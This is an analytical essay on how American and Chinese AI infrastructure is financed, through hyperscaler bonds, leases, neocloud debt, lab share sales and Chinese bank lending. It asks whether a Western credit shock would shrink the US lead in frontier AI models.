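# Would a Western credit shock narrow the US–China gap in frontier AI?

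## Why might a credit shock in the West help China in AI?

American companies fund AI largely through bond, loan and share markets. Chinese companies rely more on state banks, government funds and large technology firms' cash. The argument is that if a financial shock made Western lenders pull back, American building would slow while Chinese building continued, and the US lead in the most capable ("frontier") AI models would shrink.

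In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser under President Biden, put the US lead over China in AI at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). With a lead that small, a delay of a few months on the American side could matter a good deal. It is harder to say whether a financial shock would cause such a delay, which depends partly on how companies finance their chips.

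### How borrowed money becomes AI

Training an AI model and using it to answer users' requests both require an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips. AI compute is the total processing power of the chips available for both jobs. The chips sit in data centers, and someone has to pay for the building, the chips and the power connection well before revenue from customers covers the cost.

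Much of that spending in the United States comes from hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Most of them earn large profits from older businesses and can borrow on good terms. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from both hyperscalers and neoclouds, so if a neocloud cannot borrow, that is also a problem for the developers that rent from it.

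A bond is a loan split into pieces that investors can sell to each other. The borrower promises to pay interest and to repay the loan on a set date. Governments like the American one usually pay the lowest interest rates. A company pays more because it might fail, and its credit spread is the extra yearly interest it pays over a government bond of the same length. Traders measure spreads in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. If the government pays 4.5% and a neocloud pays 7%, the neocloud's spread is 250 basis points. Private credit is lending by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or the public bond market. Those loans seldom change hands, so outsiders have no daily price in which to see that lenders are getting nervous.

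A credit shock occurs when borrowing suddenly becomes more expensive or unavailable for reasons other than the borrower's own results.

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to fill a data center with chips and repays it in equal yearly installments over five years, since chips age fast. It pays about $244 million a year at 7% interest and about $257 million at 9%. If it collects $260 million a year in rent from customers after paying for electricity and staff, the higher rate cuts its yearly surplus from $16 million to $3 million.

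That hurts the owner, but the two extra points of interest raise the yearly bill by only about 5%, and a company that badly wants the chips might well pay it. (On a 20-year loan for the building, the same two points add about 16%.) Construction stops when a lender refuses to lend at any rate or suddenly demands a much larger surplus before signing. A company that fixed its rate last year keeps paying that rate, so a shock mostly affects new projects and old debts that fall due.

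### The five premises

For a credit shock to narrow the gap, all of the following have to hold, at least roughly:

1. American AI depends on market finance.
2. Chinese AI depends on it less.
3. Money is what sets the pace in both countries.
4. Less building soon means a smaller lead in models.
5. Governments do not cancel the effect.

Each of these five premises is plausible, but any one can fail while the other four hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. The premises are in fact related, and one that is only partly true would reduce the effect without eliminating it, so this figure shows only that five plausible premises do not make the conclusion certain.

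The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that American AI relies on capital markets, while Chinese AI relies on state banks and debt. Their essay is available in Chinese translation as *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文：AI是“帝国技术”* (2026) on the business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). American AI could still withstand a credit shock if the hyperscalers were able to keep building from their profits. *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, describes China as "more insulated" because its money comes from state investment, subsidies and private capital. It adds that this insulation is incomplete, and one reason is that private investors in China can take fright as easily as those in the US.

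The premise about money looks the weakest, because money may not be the binding constraint in either country. A binding constraint is an input whose shortage sets the pace, so that more of any other input changes little. According to Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt, the United States has the chips but an ageing electricity grid, while China has the electricity but lacks the best chips. If an American data center is already waiting for a power connection, a somewhat higher interest rate may not delay it further. In *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council names AI chips as China's key bottleneck among the main costs of developing a model.

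If Webster is right, Chinese banks could keep lending through a Western crisis without adding many frontier chips. The gap might still narrow, but only because the US had slowed down. China's steadier finance would maintain its existing pace but would not, by itself, increase it. The argument therefore depends on the credit shock slowing the US. State money would give China an actual advantage, rather than just protection, only if it also helped China move faster.

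Building fewer data centres might not slow model development either. Installed chips keep working whoever owns them, and if a neocloud went bankrupt, its creditors would have good reason to keep renting out its chips. A laboratory short of compute can move some of it from serving customers to training its next model, though it would lose revenue. Cancelling an order this year reduces compute only next year or later, and by then lenders may be lending again.

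Washington could replace some of the lost money. Chatham House expects squeezed American companies to seek defence and national security contracts, which would keep some of them going but shift their work toward military uses. Washington could also narrow the gap further by loosening export controls, the rules that limit which chips China may buy. Webster worries that a recession and a glut of unsold chips would lead American businesses to press for this, which would give China more of the chips it is short of. By contrast, Chatham House, in a forecast published less than three weeks apart from Webster's in late 2025, thought the United States might respond to a crash by imposing new controls.

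### Allison and the American bet

Nearly everyone who makes this argument writes about a bubble bursting, which is not quite a credit shock. In the Chatham House version, investors lose faith because models stop improving and profits do not arrive. American companies then shed staff, raise prices and focus on rich customers and government work, while cheap Chinese models come to dominate the rest of the world market. Models did not stop improving in 2026, so that trigger has not appeared. The argument is also about market share, and a country could supply most of the world's chatbots and still be months behind at the frontier.

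The market analyst Clem Chambers put the argument more bluntly in a June 2026 interview, saying that a burst bubble would mean "game over" for America's position. But *It's 'game over' on AI bubble, warns senior market analyst* (2026) reports that he also regards electricity as the foundation of AI development. That view fits poorly with the idea that a loss of investment would decide the race.

Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made the most discussed case that a Western credit shock might help China in AI, in *Foreign Policy* in August 2026. *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？* (虎嗅网, 2026) contains a Chinese translation. He argues that the United States has staked both its economy and its security on AI. By his figures, AI companies produced 85% of the S&P 500's gain in 2026, and AI data centers account for half of all American business investment. The largest technology companies rely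 on debt markets to pay for their plans. Laboratories also buy chips from chipmakers, which invest some of the proceeds back in the laboratories.

Allison sees several motives behind the bet. Companies are chasing fortunes in the trillions. Treasury officials, facing a deficit near 6% of GDP, hope that extraordinary productivity growth will rescue the public finances. Security strategists believe that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people in every area, will gain a decisive and irreversible advantage. Allison objects that no prudent investor puts this much into a single industry. If the bet fails, he fears economic damage worse than that of 2000 or 2008, disrupted defence plans and a collapse of confidence in American power.

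He says China has chosen a cheaper path. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together spent about a tenth as much on AI in 2025 as the American hyperscalers did. Chinese laboratories give their models away for others to run, and sell access at very low prices. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, charged about 28 cents for output that cost $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The aim is wide use across the economy, as when Google spread its free Android system while Apple sold expensive phones.

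*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also presents China's narrower investments as partly a way to avoid the risk of a bubble. On the Greek site cfir.gr, the security scholars Ariel Levite and Athanasios Platias contrast America's "cosmic bet", a phrase they take from Allison, with a Chinese portfolio in which AI is one large investment among several. They do not think China's model is necessarily better, and they list misallocation, overcapacity and political rigidity among its dangers.

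All this makes a strong case that the United States is exposed, but a weaker one that China would catch up at the frontier. Allison himself says money is plainly not China's obstacle, citing $3.6 trillion in sovereign wealth funds and a $1.2 trillion trade surplus. If Chinese laboratories can nearly match American ones on a tenth of the spending, it is not obvious why the Americans would lose their lead by spending, say, a third less.

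Both views could be right if reaching a new level of ability first costs much more than matching it a few months later, when the follower can see what worked. A credit shock would then slow the leader and let the follower narrow the gap. But the follower would struggle to pull ahead, because it would have to take on the expense of reaching each new level first.

### Baker's objection

The American economist Dean Baker draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same gap in spending. In *China's AI Bubble Burst* (2026), he notes that the STAR50, a Shanghai index that covers most of China's AI and technology companies, fell about 40% in four months. Those companies kept producing good new models during the slump, so he concludes that progress in AI does not require high share prices.

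He also doubts that a small American edge is worth much commercially. If an American car costs $50,000 and has a top speed of 120 miles an hour, and a Chinese one costs $5,000 and reaches 110, few buyers will pay for the extra speed. He thinks most uses of AI do not need a frontier model.

Baker is surely right that a share price is not an input to a training run, but his evidence is weaker than it looks. Four months is a short time, and the companies had presumably bought the chips behind those models, and done much of the research, before the slump. His example is also Chinese, and if Chinese AI really does depend less on markets, its survival of a market fall is weak evidence of what would happen to an American neocloud with a loan coming due. Baker himself allows that a crash might slow the frenzy of data-center building, which he would welcome. The argument for a narrower gap starts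 from that slowdown.

### Three kinds of shock

Much of this disagreement arises because people have different events in mind. A borrower's interest rate is the government's rate plus a spread, and the effect of a shock depends on whether the government's rate moves, the spread moves, or only share prices move.

In a shock confined to AI borrowers, the spread on their debt widens while the rest of the economy borrows as before. For example, one large neocloud might default, and insurers might then stop lending to all the others, including those whose customers pay on time. Neoclouds suffer first, and hyperscalers with cash can buy their chips and half-built sites cheaply, so some of the lost construction resumes under new owners. Because there is little damage outside AI, the central bank has no strong reason to step in. The direct effect on China is small, but this is also the case in which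 Webster's glut of chips, and the lobbying to sell them abroad, seems most likely.

In a general Western credit crunch, all borrowers would pay more or be unable to borrow. Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, described one possible cause in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, in an essay that appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026). Earlier bubbles often burst after central banks raised rates, but Sharma expects that this time investors worried about government debt may push up long-term rates themselves. That would squeeze AI companies that have grown used to circular deals and off-balance-sheet lease debts. Even strong hyperscalers would pay more to borrow, while their customers cut budgets. The US government would face far more pressure for a rescue than in a shock limited to AI, and the rescue would cost far more. By Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt's figures,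 it already spent more on interest than on defence in 2024. Sharma expects the damage to spread from America to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so China would probably be hurt too.

A fall in share prices alone, which is not a credit shock, best fits Baker's argument. Lenders keep lending and construction goes on. The fall hurts households and companies that raise money by selling new shares. Webster cites an estimate by Gita Gopinath, formerly chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, that a correction could wipe out $20 trillion of American household wealth. But a fall in share prices may soon reduce lending too. Lenders feel safe with a company that owes $10 billion while investors value its shares at $50 billion. If the shares drop to $5 billion, lenders may refuse to renew the loan, even though the company's chips are used as much as before.

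## How is the American AI buildout paid for?

If lenders stopped lending, some American AI companies would have to stop building within weeks, while others could carry on for years. The buildout is paid for in four main ways. A hyperscaler can spend its own profits and sell bonds in its own name. A special-purpose company, which exists only to own one project, can borrow so that the hyperscaler does not have to. A neocloud or a data-center developer can borrow against its chips or its future rent. An AI laboratory can sell shares to raise money for renting compute.

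### Hyperscaler profits and bonds

The largest source of funding is the technology companies' own cash flow. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the other hyperscalers expect about $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (2026), which relays reporting by the American technology site The Information. Much of that money comes from customers who buy advertising, cloud services and other products. Strong cash flows held down hyperscaler borrowing until this year, according to the Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report, as summarized in 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026).

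Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle no longer bring in enough cash to cover their capital spending. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*, calculates from company filings that Amazon's business brought in $42.4 billion in the quarter to September, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Amazon's free cash flow, the difference between the two, was about minus $35 billion. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion and Oracle's minus $5.4 billion.

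Hyperscalers cover the shortfall by selling bonds. A pension fund that buys one is lending to the whole company, so advertising or software revenue pays the interest even if the new data center fails. Microsoft priced $25 billion of bonds on October 30 (dpa-AFX, *Microsoft Prices $25 Bln Of Senior Unsecured Notes Offering*, 2026). It was the company's first sale of this kind in the United States in more than nine years, according to Azhar (*Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*, 2026). Microsoft plans $170 billion of capital spending in 2026, partly to serve OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 金融界 (*微软(MSFT.US)终于动用债券市场*, 2026), and the bonds would cover about 15% of that.

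Goldman Sachs had forecast $250 billion of hyperscaler borrowing for 2026. By early November it had counted $296 billion, and it expects another $440 billion in 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). The company figures below come from Brill's *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026), and the last two rows come from Goldman.

| Borrower | Debt sold in 2026 |
|---|---|
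| Amazon | $99 billion, about $36 billion of it in foreign currencies |
| Alphabet | $80 billion, about $35 billion of it in foreign currencies |
| Meta | $25 billion |
| Oracle | $25 billion |
| Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and others, from late October to early November | $67 billion |
| Total by early November | $296 billion |

Brill published on November 30, but his statement that Microsoft had sold no debt this year was a month out of date. His figures for the four companies add up to $229 billion, exactly Goldman's total minus the last $67 billion, so they probably stop in October.

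The same five companies issued roughly $35 billion of debt a year from 2020 to 2024 and $93 billion in 2025, according to figures from the fund manager Vanguard in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*.

Totals for all AI borrowers are larger, but they vary. 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026) gives $599 billion worldwide by late November, against $226 billion in all of 2025. Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve had already counted more than $680 billion by October, up from $130 billion in 2023. The two totals use different definitions, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), and each includes some debt that the other leaves out. The Fed, for instance, includes some bonds that companies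 sell privately to large institutions but excludes other private placements. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) gives an expected total above $800 billion for the full year, about what the Fed's count would reach at its current pace. On any of these figures, the hyperscalers' own bonds make up less than half of AI borrowing.

Bank of America expects $685 billion of AI borrowing in 2027, 31% more than its figure for this year. Almost all of the increase would come from private credit, the least transparent part of the market.

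Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit for the fund manager Invesco, thinks the hyperscalers can carry all this debt. Since the end of 2024 they have added $365 billion of debt and $323 billion of EBITDA (yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). The debt is a total they owe once, whereas the extra earnings should arrive every year, which supports Brill's view. But EBITDA leaves out the fast-growing cost of chips wearing out, so a company can report soaring EBITDA while running out of cash.

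Brill expects that. He forecasts hyperscaler free cash flow of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and a return to positive figures by 2029, based on projections that EBITDA will grow 30% a year. Invesco may hold these companies' bonds, which would give him a reason to sound reassuring. But he also says he is keeping money back to buy more of them at lower prices, so he could also benefit if prices fell.

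Suppose bond markets closed to the hyperscalers for all of 2027. If they had planned to invest $700 billion and were left $200 billion short, they could cover the shortfall by cutting investment by a little under 30%, to about $500 billion. They could cut less if they drew on savings, but they would have to cut more if they kept paying dividends.

Existing debt would add little to the financial strain. Moltzen lists only $9.5 billion of Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon bonds due in the first half of 2027.

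### Companies that exist to borrow

Suppose a hyperscaler wants a $10 billion site but does not want $10 billion of new debt in its accounts. A developer or an investment fund can set up a special-purpose company that owns only the site. Investors put in perhaps $2 billion, lenders supply the other $8 billion, and the hyperscaler signs a long lease. Its rent repays the loan. The hyperscaler has promised to pay for most of the site, but the loan does not appear on its balance sheet, and under American accounting rules neither does the lease until it begins.

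Lichtenberg reports that seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started and made more than $2 trillion of other commitments. Some of these other commitments are take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for an agreed amount even if it uses less. Others are residual value guarantees, in which a company promises to make up the difference if chips or buildings later sell for less than an agreed price. The same seven companies have about $800 billion of ordinary debt.

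Adding the $3 trillion to the $800 billion would overstate the debt, because much of the lease money buys years of future use and a guarantee costs nothing if the chips hold their value. The Fed also counts a dollar due in fifteen years the same as a dollar due tomorrow. Fed Governor Michael Barr described the figure as a "potential maximum nominal value". Still, a company cannot easily get out of a lease in a downturn, and lenders assume this when they lend.

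A company owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital is developing a New Mexico site for Oracle with an $18 billion loan. In September 2026, after delays to the site's power supply, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, arguing that events outside its control should excuse or postpone its obligations. People familiar with the loan told The Information that Oracle must pay the rent even if the power never arrives. If they are right, the lenders will be repaid even if Oracle can't use the site. One banker still expected the episode to make some lenders demand tougher terms.

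### French and Japanese lenders

The banks behind these projects are often not American. 华尔街见闻 names three of them:

- Société Générale of France led the $7.1 billion debt financing for the first site of Stargate, the data-center program of OpenAI and Oracle.
- The Japanese bank MUFG, together with JPMorgan, led $38 billion of financing for two other Oracle projects.
- SMBC, also Japanese, helped lead the $18 billion New Mexico loan.

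A lead bank usually passes much of a loan on to other lenders, so these three do not hold the full $63 billion. But they decide which projects reach those lenders, and all three have become choosier about data centers.

Hyperscalers also sell bonds abroad. According to Brill's figures, Amazon and Alphabet raised about 40% of their money in foreign currencies. In the eight days to November 5, four hyperscalers borrowed $50 billion and 15 billion euros, and Alphabet borrowed another 6 billion Canadian dollars two weeks later.

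This is why the exposure is Western, counting Japan as part of the West. A banking crisis in Paris or Tokyo could delay a data center in New Mexico even if American investors stayed calm. If the panic were confined to the United States, Oracle and Amazon would still have some foreign lenders who had not panicked.

### Neoclouds and developers

Developers provide buildings with power connections, and neoclouds fill them with chips. Neither has another large business, such as a search engine or an online shop, to pay the bills in a bad year. They borrow against specific assets or income, usually the chips or the rent. Many of their bonds are high-yield or "junk" bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. Companies sold about $55 billion of AI-related junk bonds between the start of 2026 and early autumn.

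CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner now developing a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at an interest rate of 7.875%. Investors paid only 98.5 cents for each dollar of bonds and required CleanSpark to repay the debt gradually. They wanted these terms because they worried about whether the site would be finished, even though Meta, which will pay the rent, is very creditworthy. Brill sees lenders across the market increasingly preferring completed projects to ones still under construction.

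Chips are poor collateral because they lose value quickly. Chipmakers therefore sometimes guarantee the resale value of chips that a borrower pledges, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) explains. The guarantee reassures the lender, but it would cost the chipmaker most in a glut, when its own sales would also be falling.

High-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms) hold much of the riskier debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, though that figure covers companies ranging from large technology firms to power utilities.

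### Shares in the laboratories

Labs with large losses make poor borrowers, so they sell shares. Because shareholders cannot demand repayment, money already raised this way is the least likely of the buildout's funding to be withdrawn, but raising more is difficult.

Anthropic's draft listing documents showed commitments to spend more than $500 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to 华尔街见闻. The company reportedly had a net loss of $42 billion in 2025. Customers, lenders or new shareholders will have to supply the money for those commitments.

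Companies can raise money by selling shares instead of borrowing, but few manage to list on a stock exchange while lenders are panicking. By early autumn, SB Energy and Nscale, which are developing data-center capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic, had published listing documents with no firm dates.

Hyperscalers and chip designers own stakes in the labs and neoclouds that buy from them. If a shock made these suppliers more cautious about investing, their customers would lose funding and the suppliers would lose some revenue.

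### How one promise supports another

A single building often combines the four routes. In a hypothetical deal, a lab signs a 15-year lease with a developer, who uses it to apply for a bank loan. The bank refuses because of the lab's losses. A hyperscaler that owns part of the lab then guarantees the rent, so the bank can treat the loan almost as if the hyperscaler were the tenant. Construction starts, although neither the lab nor the developer could have borrowed the money alone.

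According to the Fed, such arrangements let strong companies support weaker ones "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the strong ones. They make a chain of small failures less likely, because if the lab stops paying, the hyperscaler pays instead, so the bank still gets its money and the chips keep running.

But these guarantees shift the risk to the hyperscalers. In a bad enough year, a hyperscaler might have to pay several tenants' rent just as it was losing access to the bond market. A guarantee also protects only the loan it covers, so the next building needs a new one, and a hyperscaler already short of cash would have good reason to refuse. Outsiders cannot easily tell who has guaranteed what, and Barr thinks this would make a sell-off worse.

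### When does higher interest kill a project?

Suppose a building costs $2 billion without its chips. The developer puts in $400 million and borrows $1.6 billion, close to the $1.59 billion that Applied Digital raised in June for a CoreWeave site in North Dakota. A tenant signs a 15-year lease that brings in $250 million a year after running costs. The developer repays the loan in equal yearly payments over the same 15 years. For simplicity, the building is worth nothing at the end.

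| Interest rate | Yearly loan payment | Left for the developer | Developer's yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $176 million | $74 million | 17% |
| 8% | $187 million | $63 million | 13% |
| 9% | $198 million | $52 million | 10% |
| 10% | $210 million | $40 million | 5% |
| 11% | $223 million | $27 million | Under 1% |

If the developer requires a 12% return, as in 华尔街见闻's illustration, the project stops being worthwhile at an interest rate of about 8.4%, even if the tenant is perfectly reliable and the building is full. Real borrowers are near that rate. CleanSpark's bonds cost it slightly more than 8% once the discount is included. Applied Digital paid 7%, but investors had wanted 10% on the same project six months earlier (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*).

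A nervous lender may also lend less. At 10% interest, the rent is only 1.19 times the loan payment. If the lender required rent of 1.3 times the payment, it would lend about $1.46 billion, and the developer would have to put in another $137 million. The developer's return on its larger stake would be under 7%.

The tenant could still rescue the project by paying more rent. At 10% interest, an increase of about 8% would bring the developer's return back to 12%. A lab that is desperate for compute might well agree, since the building is only part of the cost of a working data center. 华尔街见闻 quotes a bond manager saying that many companies care more about getting capacity running than about borrowing costs. When the article was published, no lender or borrower had pulled a major deal.

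So projects that had already fixed the rent but not the long-term interest rate would be in the most trouble. Until they fix that rate, developers often rely on a bridge loan, a short loan that they plan to replace with a longer one. Moltzen's newsletter links to a recent example, a $1.125 billion bridge loan to the developer Core Scientific. If the market for long-term loans closes before the bridge loan falls due, the developer has a serious problem.

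### Who would stop first?

Traders pay far more to insure against CoreWeave failing to repay its debts than they do for Oracle or Nvidia. On November 30, according to Moltzen, five years of cover on $10 million of CoreWeave's debt cost $2.3 million up front and $500,000 a year, or $4.8 million in total if CoreWeave does not default in that time. The five-year total was about $1.5 million for Oracle and $660,000 for Nvidia. Among hyperscalers, Oracle pays 8.65% on bonds due in 2046, Meta pays 7.35% and Microsoft 6.15%.

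These prices measure the risk of default, which is not quite the same as the risk that construction stops. The ranking below also accounts for how soon each borrower needs new money. The timings are rough guesses.

| Borrower, most exposed first | What a credit shock would do | Frontier training that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with unfinished sites and no long-term loan | Stop work within weeks or months | Little now, much more in one or two years |
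| Neoclouds such as CoreWeave | Stop new chip orders within months, while existing chips keep running | Some, mainly at labs that rent |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Force cuts once cash ran low | All of their own |
| Oracle | Make new sites very expensive and delay some | A good deal of OpenAI's planned growth |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | Force spending cuts, but not a halt | All of Google's and Meta's, and much of Anthropic's |
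| Microsoft | Do the least damage | Part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's |

Higher interest rates alone might have very little effect on the bottom half of this table. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group who buys these bonds, asks in *Chief Investment Officer* whether a company that expects AI to return 30% or more cares about another half or full percentage point of interest. He concludes "Maybe not," and expects that indifference to keep pushing the bonds' prices down.

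The last column is the least certain, because labs do not publish how they divide their training among the companies they rent from, but the broad pattern seems clear. OpenAI looks the most exposed of the leading labs, since much of its planned capacity depends on Oracle and on developers who borrow project by project. Anthropic also needs outside money to cover its losses, but it rents heavily from hyperscalers, which could keep building for longer in a credit shock. Google trains its models in its own data centers, mostly on its own chips, and pays for both from one of the world's most profitable businesses.

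That matters because the American lead over China is the lead of the most advanced American lab. A shock that crippled the neoclouds and delayed OpenAI's next sites by a year could leave that lead almost unchanged if Google kept training at full speed.

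## How is the Chinese AI buildout paid for?

Chinese technology companies pay for most of the country's AI buildout themselves, out of profits, savings, loans and share sales. State money goes mainly to chip factories, small companies and local projects. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt instead described Chinese AI as dependent on state banks and debt. The difference matters because a private company that sells shares in Hong Kong is less protected from a market panic than a state fund is.

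Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan (about $139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, a survey from September. That is double the 2025 figure but only 15–20% of the American level. Rhodium expects spending to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027.

### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, had capital spending of 81.4 billion yuan ($12 billion) between July and September 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier. Its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan (李, *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*, 2026). Not all of the capital spending went on AI, since it also covers land, offices and intellectual property (东方财富网, *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元*, 2026).

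Much of Tencent's shortfall in free cash flow came from paying suppliers early for computing power. 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) puts these prepayments at about 86 billion yuan. Without them, free cash flow would have been positive, at 16.9 billion yuan. Tencent also paid 65.1 billion yuan for capital spending in the quarter, bringing the total to about 151 billion yuan, or $23 billion. Its ordinary business covered a little over half of that, and savings or borrowing had to cover the rest.

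Tencent's managers expect cash spending to stay near this peak through 2027 and then fall, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). They have signed long-term supply contracts, so they expect to prepay less.

Alibaba, the online shopping and cloud company, spent 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter, after 67.8 billion in the quarter before. Its free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion, according to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Alibaba's profit tripled, but much of the rise came from gains in the value of its shareholdings. Those gains would shrink if the market fell, and Alibaba can't spend them unless it sells the shares.

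Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects the company's investment to be heaviest in 2027 and early 2028, and its cash flow to be positive by late 2028. He also said Alibaba may cut its long-term building plans because government rules on computing power are changing, not because it lacks money.

ByteDance, the private owner of TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, may be the biggest spender. It is discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion this year and perhaps $100 billion next year, according to unnamed sources cited in 丁 (2026), *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. Spending $70 billion would equal half of Rhodium's total for all the companies it counts, so either ByteDance will spend less or the total is too low. ByteDance made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by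 AI Spending*. At that pace, a year's profit would pay for a little under 60% of a $70 billion plan.

The Chinese companies have much the same cash problem as the American ones. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. Over the same period, the combined free cash flow of the five large American hyperscalers fell from $191 billion to $14 billion.

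The money for China's AI buildout comes largely from advertising and online shopping, so it depends on Chinese households. A frozen bond market in New York would not stop them from shopping on Alibaba. But they were already spending cautiously, with retail sales growing only 0.2% in the second quarter, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

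### Loans, shares and bonds

The big companies are filling the gap in different ways. ByteDance borrowed $29.6 billion from banks in September. It had planned to borrow $20 billion, but the banks offered more than $30 billion. The interest rate is 68 basis points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight dollar loans, down from 85 on its earlier offshore borrowing. Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated the loan, but the 15 Chinese banks among the 28 lenders supplied 64% of the money, according to 张 (2026), in *报道：腾讯拟发行最高50亿美元离岸债券，中国科技巨头加速锁定AI算力*.

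Chinese banks, the largest of which are mostly state-controlled, supplied more than half of that loan. But the loan is in dollars, two American banks arranged it, and foreign lenders put in $10.7 billion. The deal therefore does not fit very well with either of the usual accounts of how the buildout is paid for.

Alibaba sold HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares in August. DeepSeek raised its first outside money in June, about 51 billion yuan. It then sought about 50 billion more, and strong demand may bring that second round close to 100 billion. The largest backers are Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Zhipu, another AI laboratory, began raising $5 billion from shares and convertible bonds (bonds that investors can swap for shares), according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026).

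Tencent preferred ordinary bonds. It raised almost $4.7 billion in June and $5.7 billion in October, when investors placed orders for more than $23 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent raises $7.2b in debt sale as demand defies AI scrutiny* (2026). About $1.8 billion of the October sale was in dollars, and the rest was in offshore yuan, which trades outside mainland China. Chinese companies in general now prefer to borrow in offshore yuan because it is cheaper than borrowing in dollars, as Yicai Global's *Chinese Firms Turn to Dim Sum Bonds for Offshore Financing* explains.

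Chinese AI companies have raised very little from bonds. American hyperscalers sold $296 billion of them, nearly thirty times as much. Rhodium wrote in September that Chinese AI companies had not yet turned to bonds, which is too strong because Tencent has sold some.

### How a priority in Beijing becomes a loan

Two Communist Party commissions, one for technology and one for finance, have set the broad direction of state lending since 2023. According to Zongyuan Zoe Liu's *China's Economic Grand Strategy*, ministries then decide which companies and projects qualify and send the list to banks. A bank can turn down anyone on the list. If it does lend, it can then borrow 60% of the amount from the central bank, the People's Bank of China, through a relending facility for loans to named sectors. The central bank's loan has a low interest rate and lasts one year, and the bank can renew it twice.

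Suppose a bank lends 100 million yuan at 3% and its ordinary funding costs 2%, giving it a margin of one percentage point. If it refinances 60 million yuan at 1.25%, the central bank's rate since January 2026, its average funding cost falls to 1.55% and its margin rises to 1.45 points, which adds 450,000 yuan a year. That may be enough to persuade a hesitant bank to lend to a sound borrower, but it does little to offset the risk of lending to a weak one, because the bank still bears any default losses. If one extra borrower in 200 failed each year and repaid nothing, the losses would exceed the gain.

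The central bank raised the facility's limit to 1.2 trillion yuan in January, enough to support 2 trillion yuan of loans. Banks had lent 1.5 trillion yuan under it by April, but only 219 billion was in technology-innovation loans. The rest was for new equipment across many industries. On April 30 regulators added 14 sectors, including AI and semiconductors, according to Trivium China's *Regulators expand relending facility to include AI, semiconductors* (2026). It is unclear how much has since reached AI companies.

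Besides having access to cheap funding, Chinese banks are under pressure to lend to technology companies. Bankers told Reuters in March that this lending now affects the performance reviews of bank presidents and their branches (The Standard, 2026). One loan officer called it "a political mandate." A bank in Jiangsu province aimed to increase its new loans to such companies by 30% in 2026.

Most of these loans are far too small for a frontier laboratory. One government program guarantees up to 80% of the lender's risk on loans to small technology companies. In 2025 it helped about 34,400 companies borrow 140 billion yuan, an average of about 4 million yuan, or $600,000, each. State banks have also begun to offer "token loans" based on how much computing an AI company uses. These are typically worth only several million yuan per borrower, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Banks Launch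 ‘Token Loans’ to Fund AI Firms* (2026). By comparison, DeepSeek's order of Huawei chips for one planned data center in Inner Mongolia is worth about $2.56 billion.

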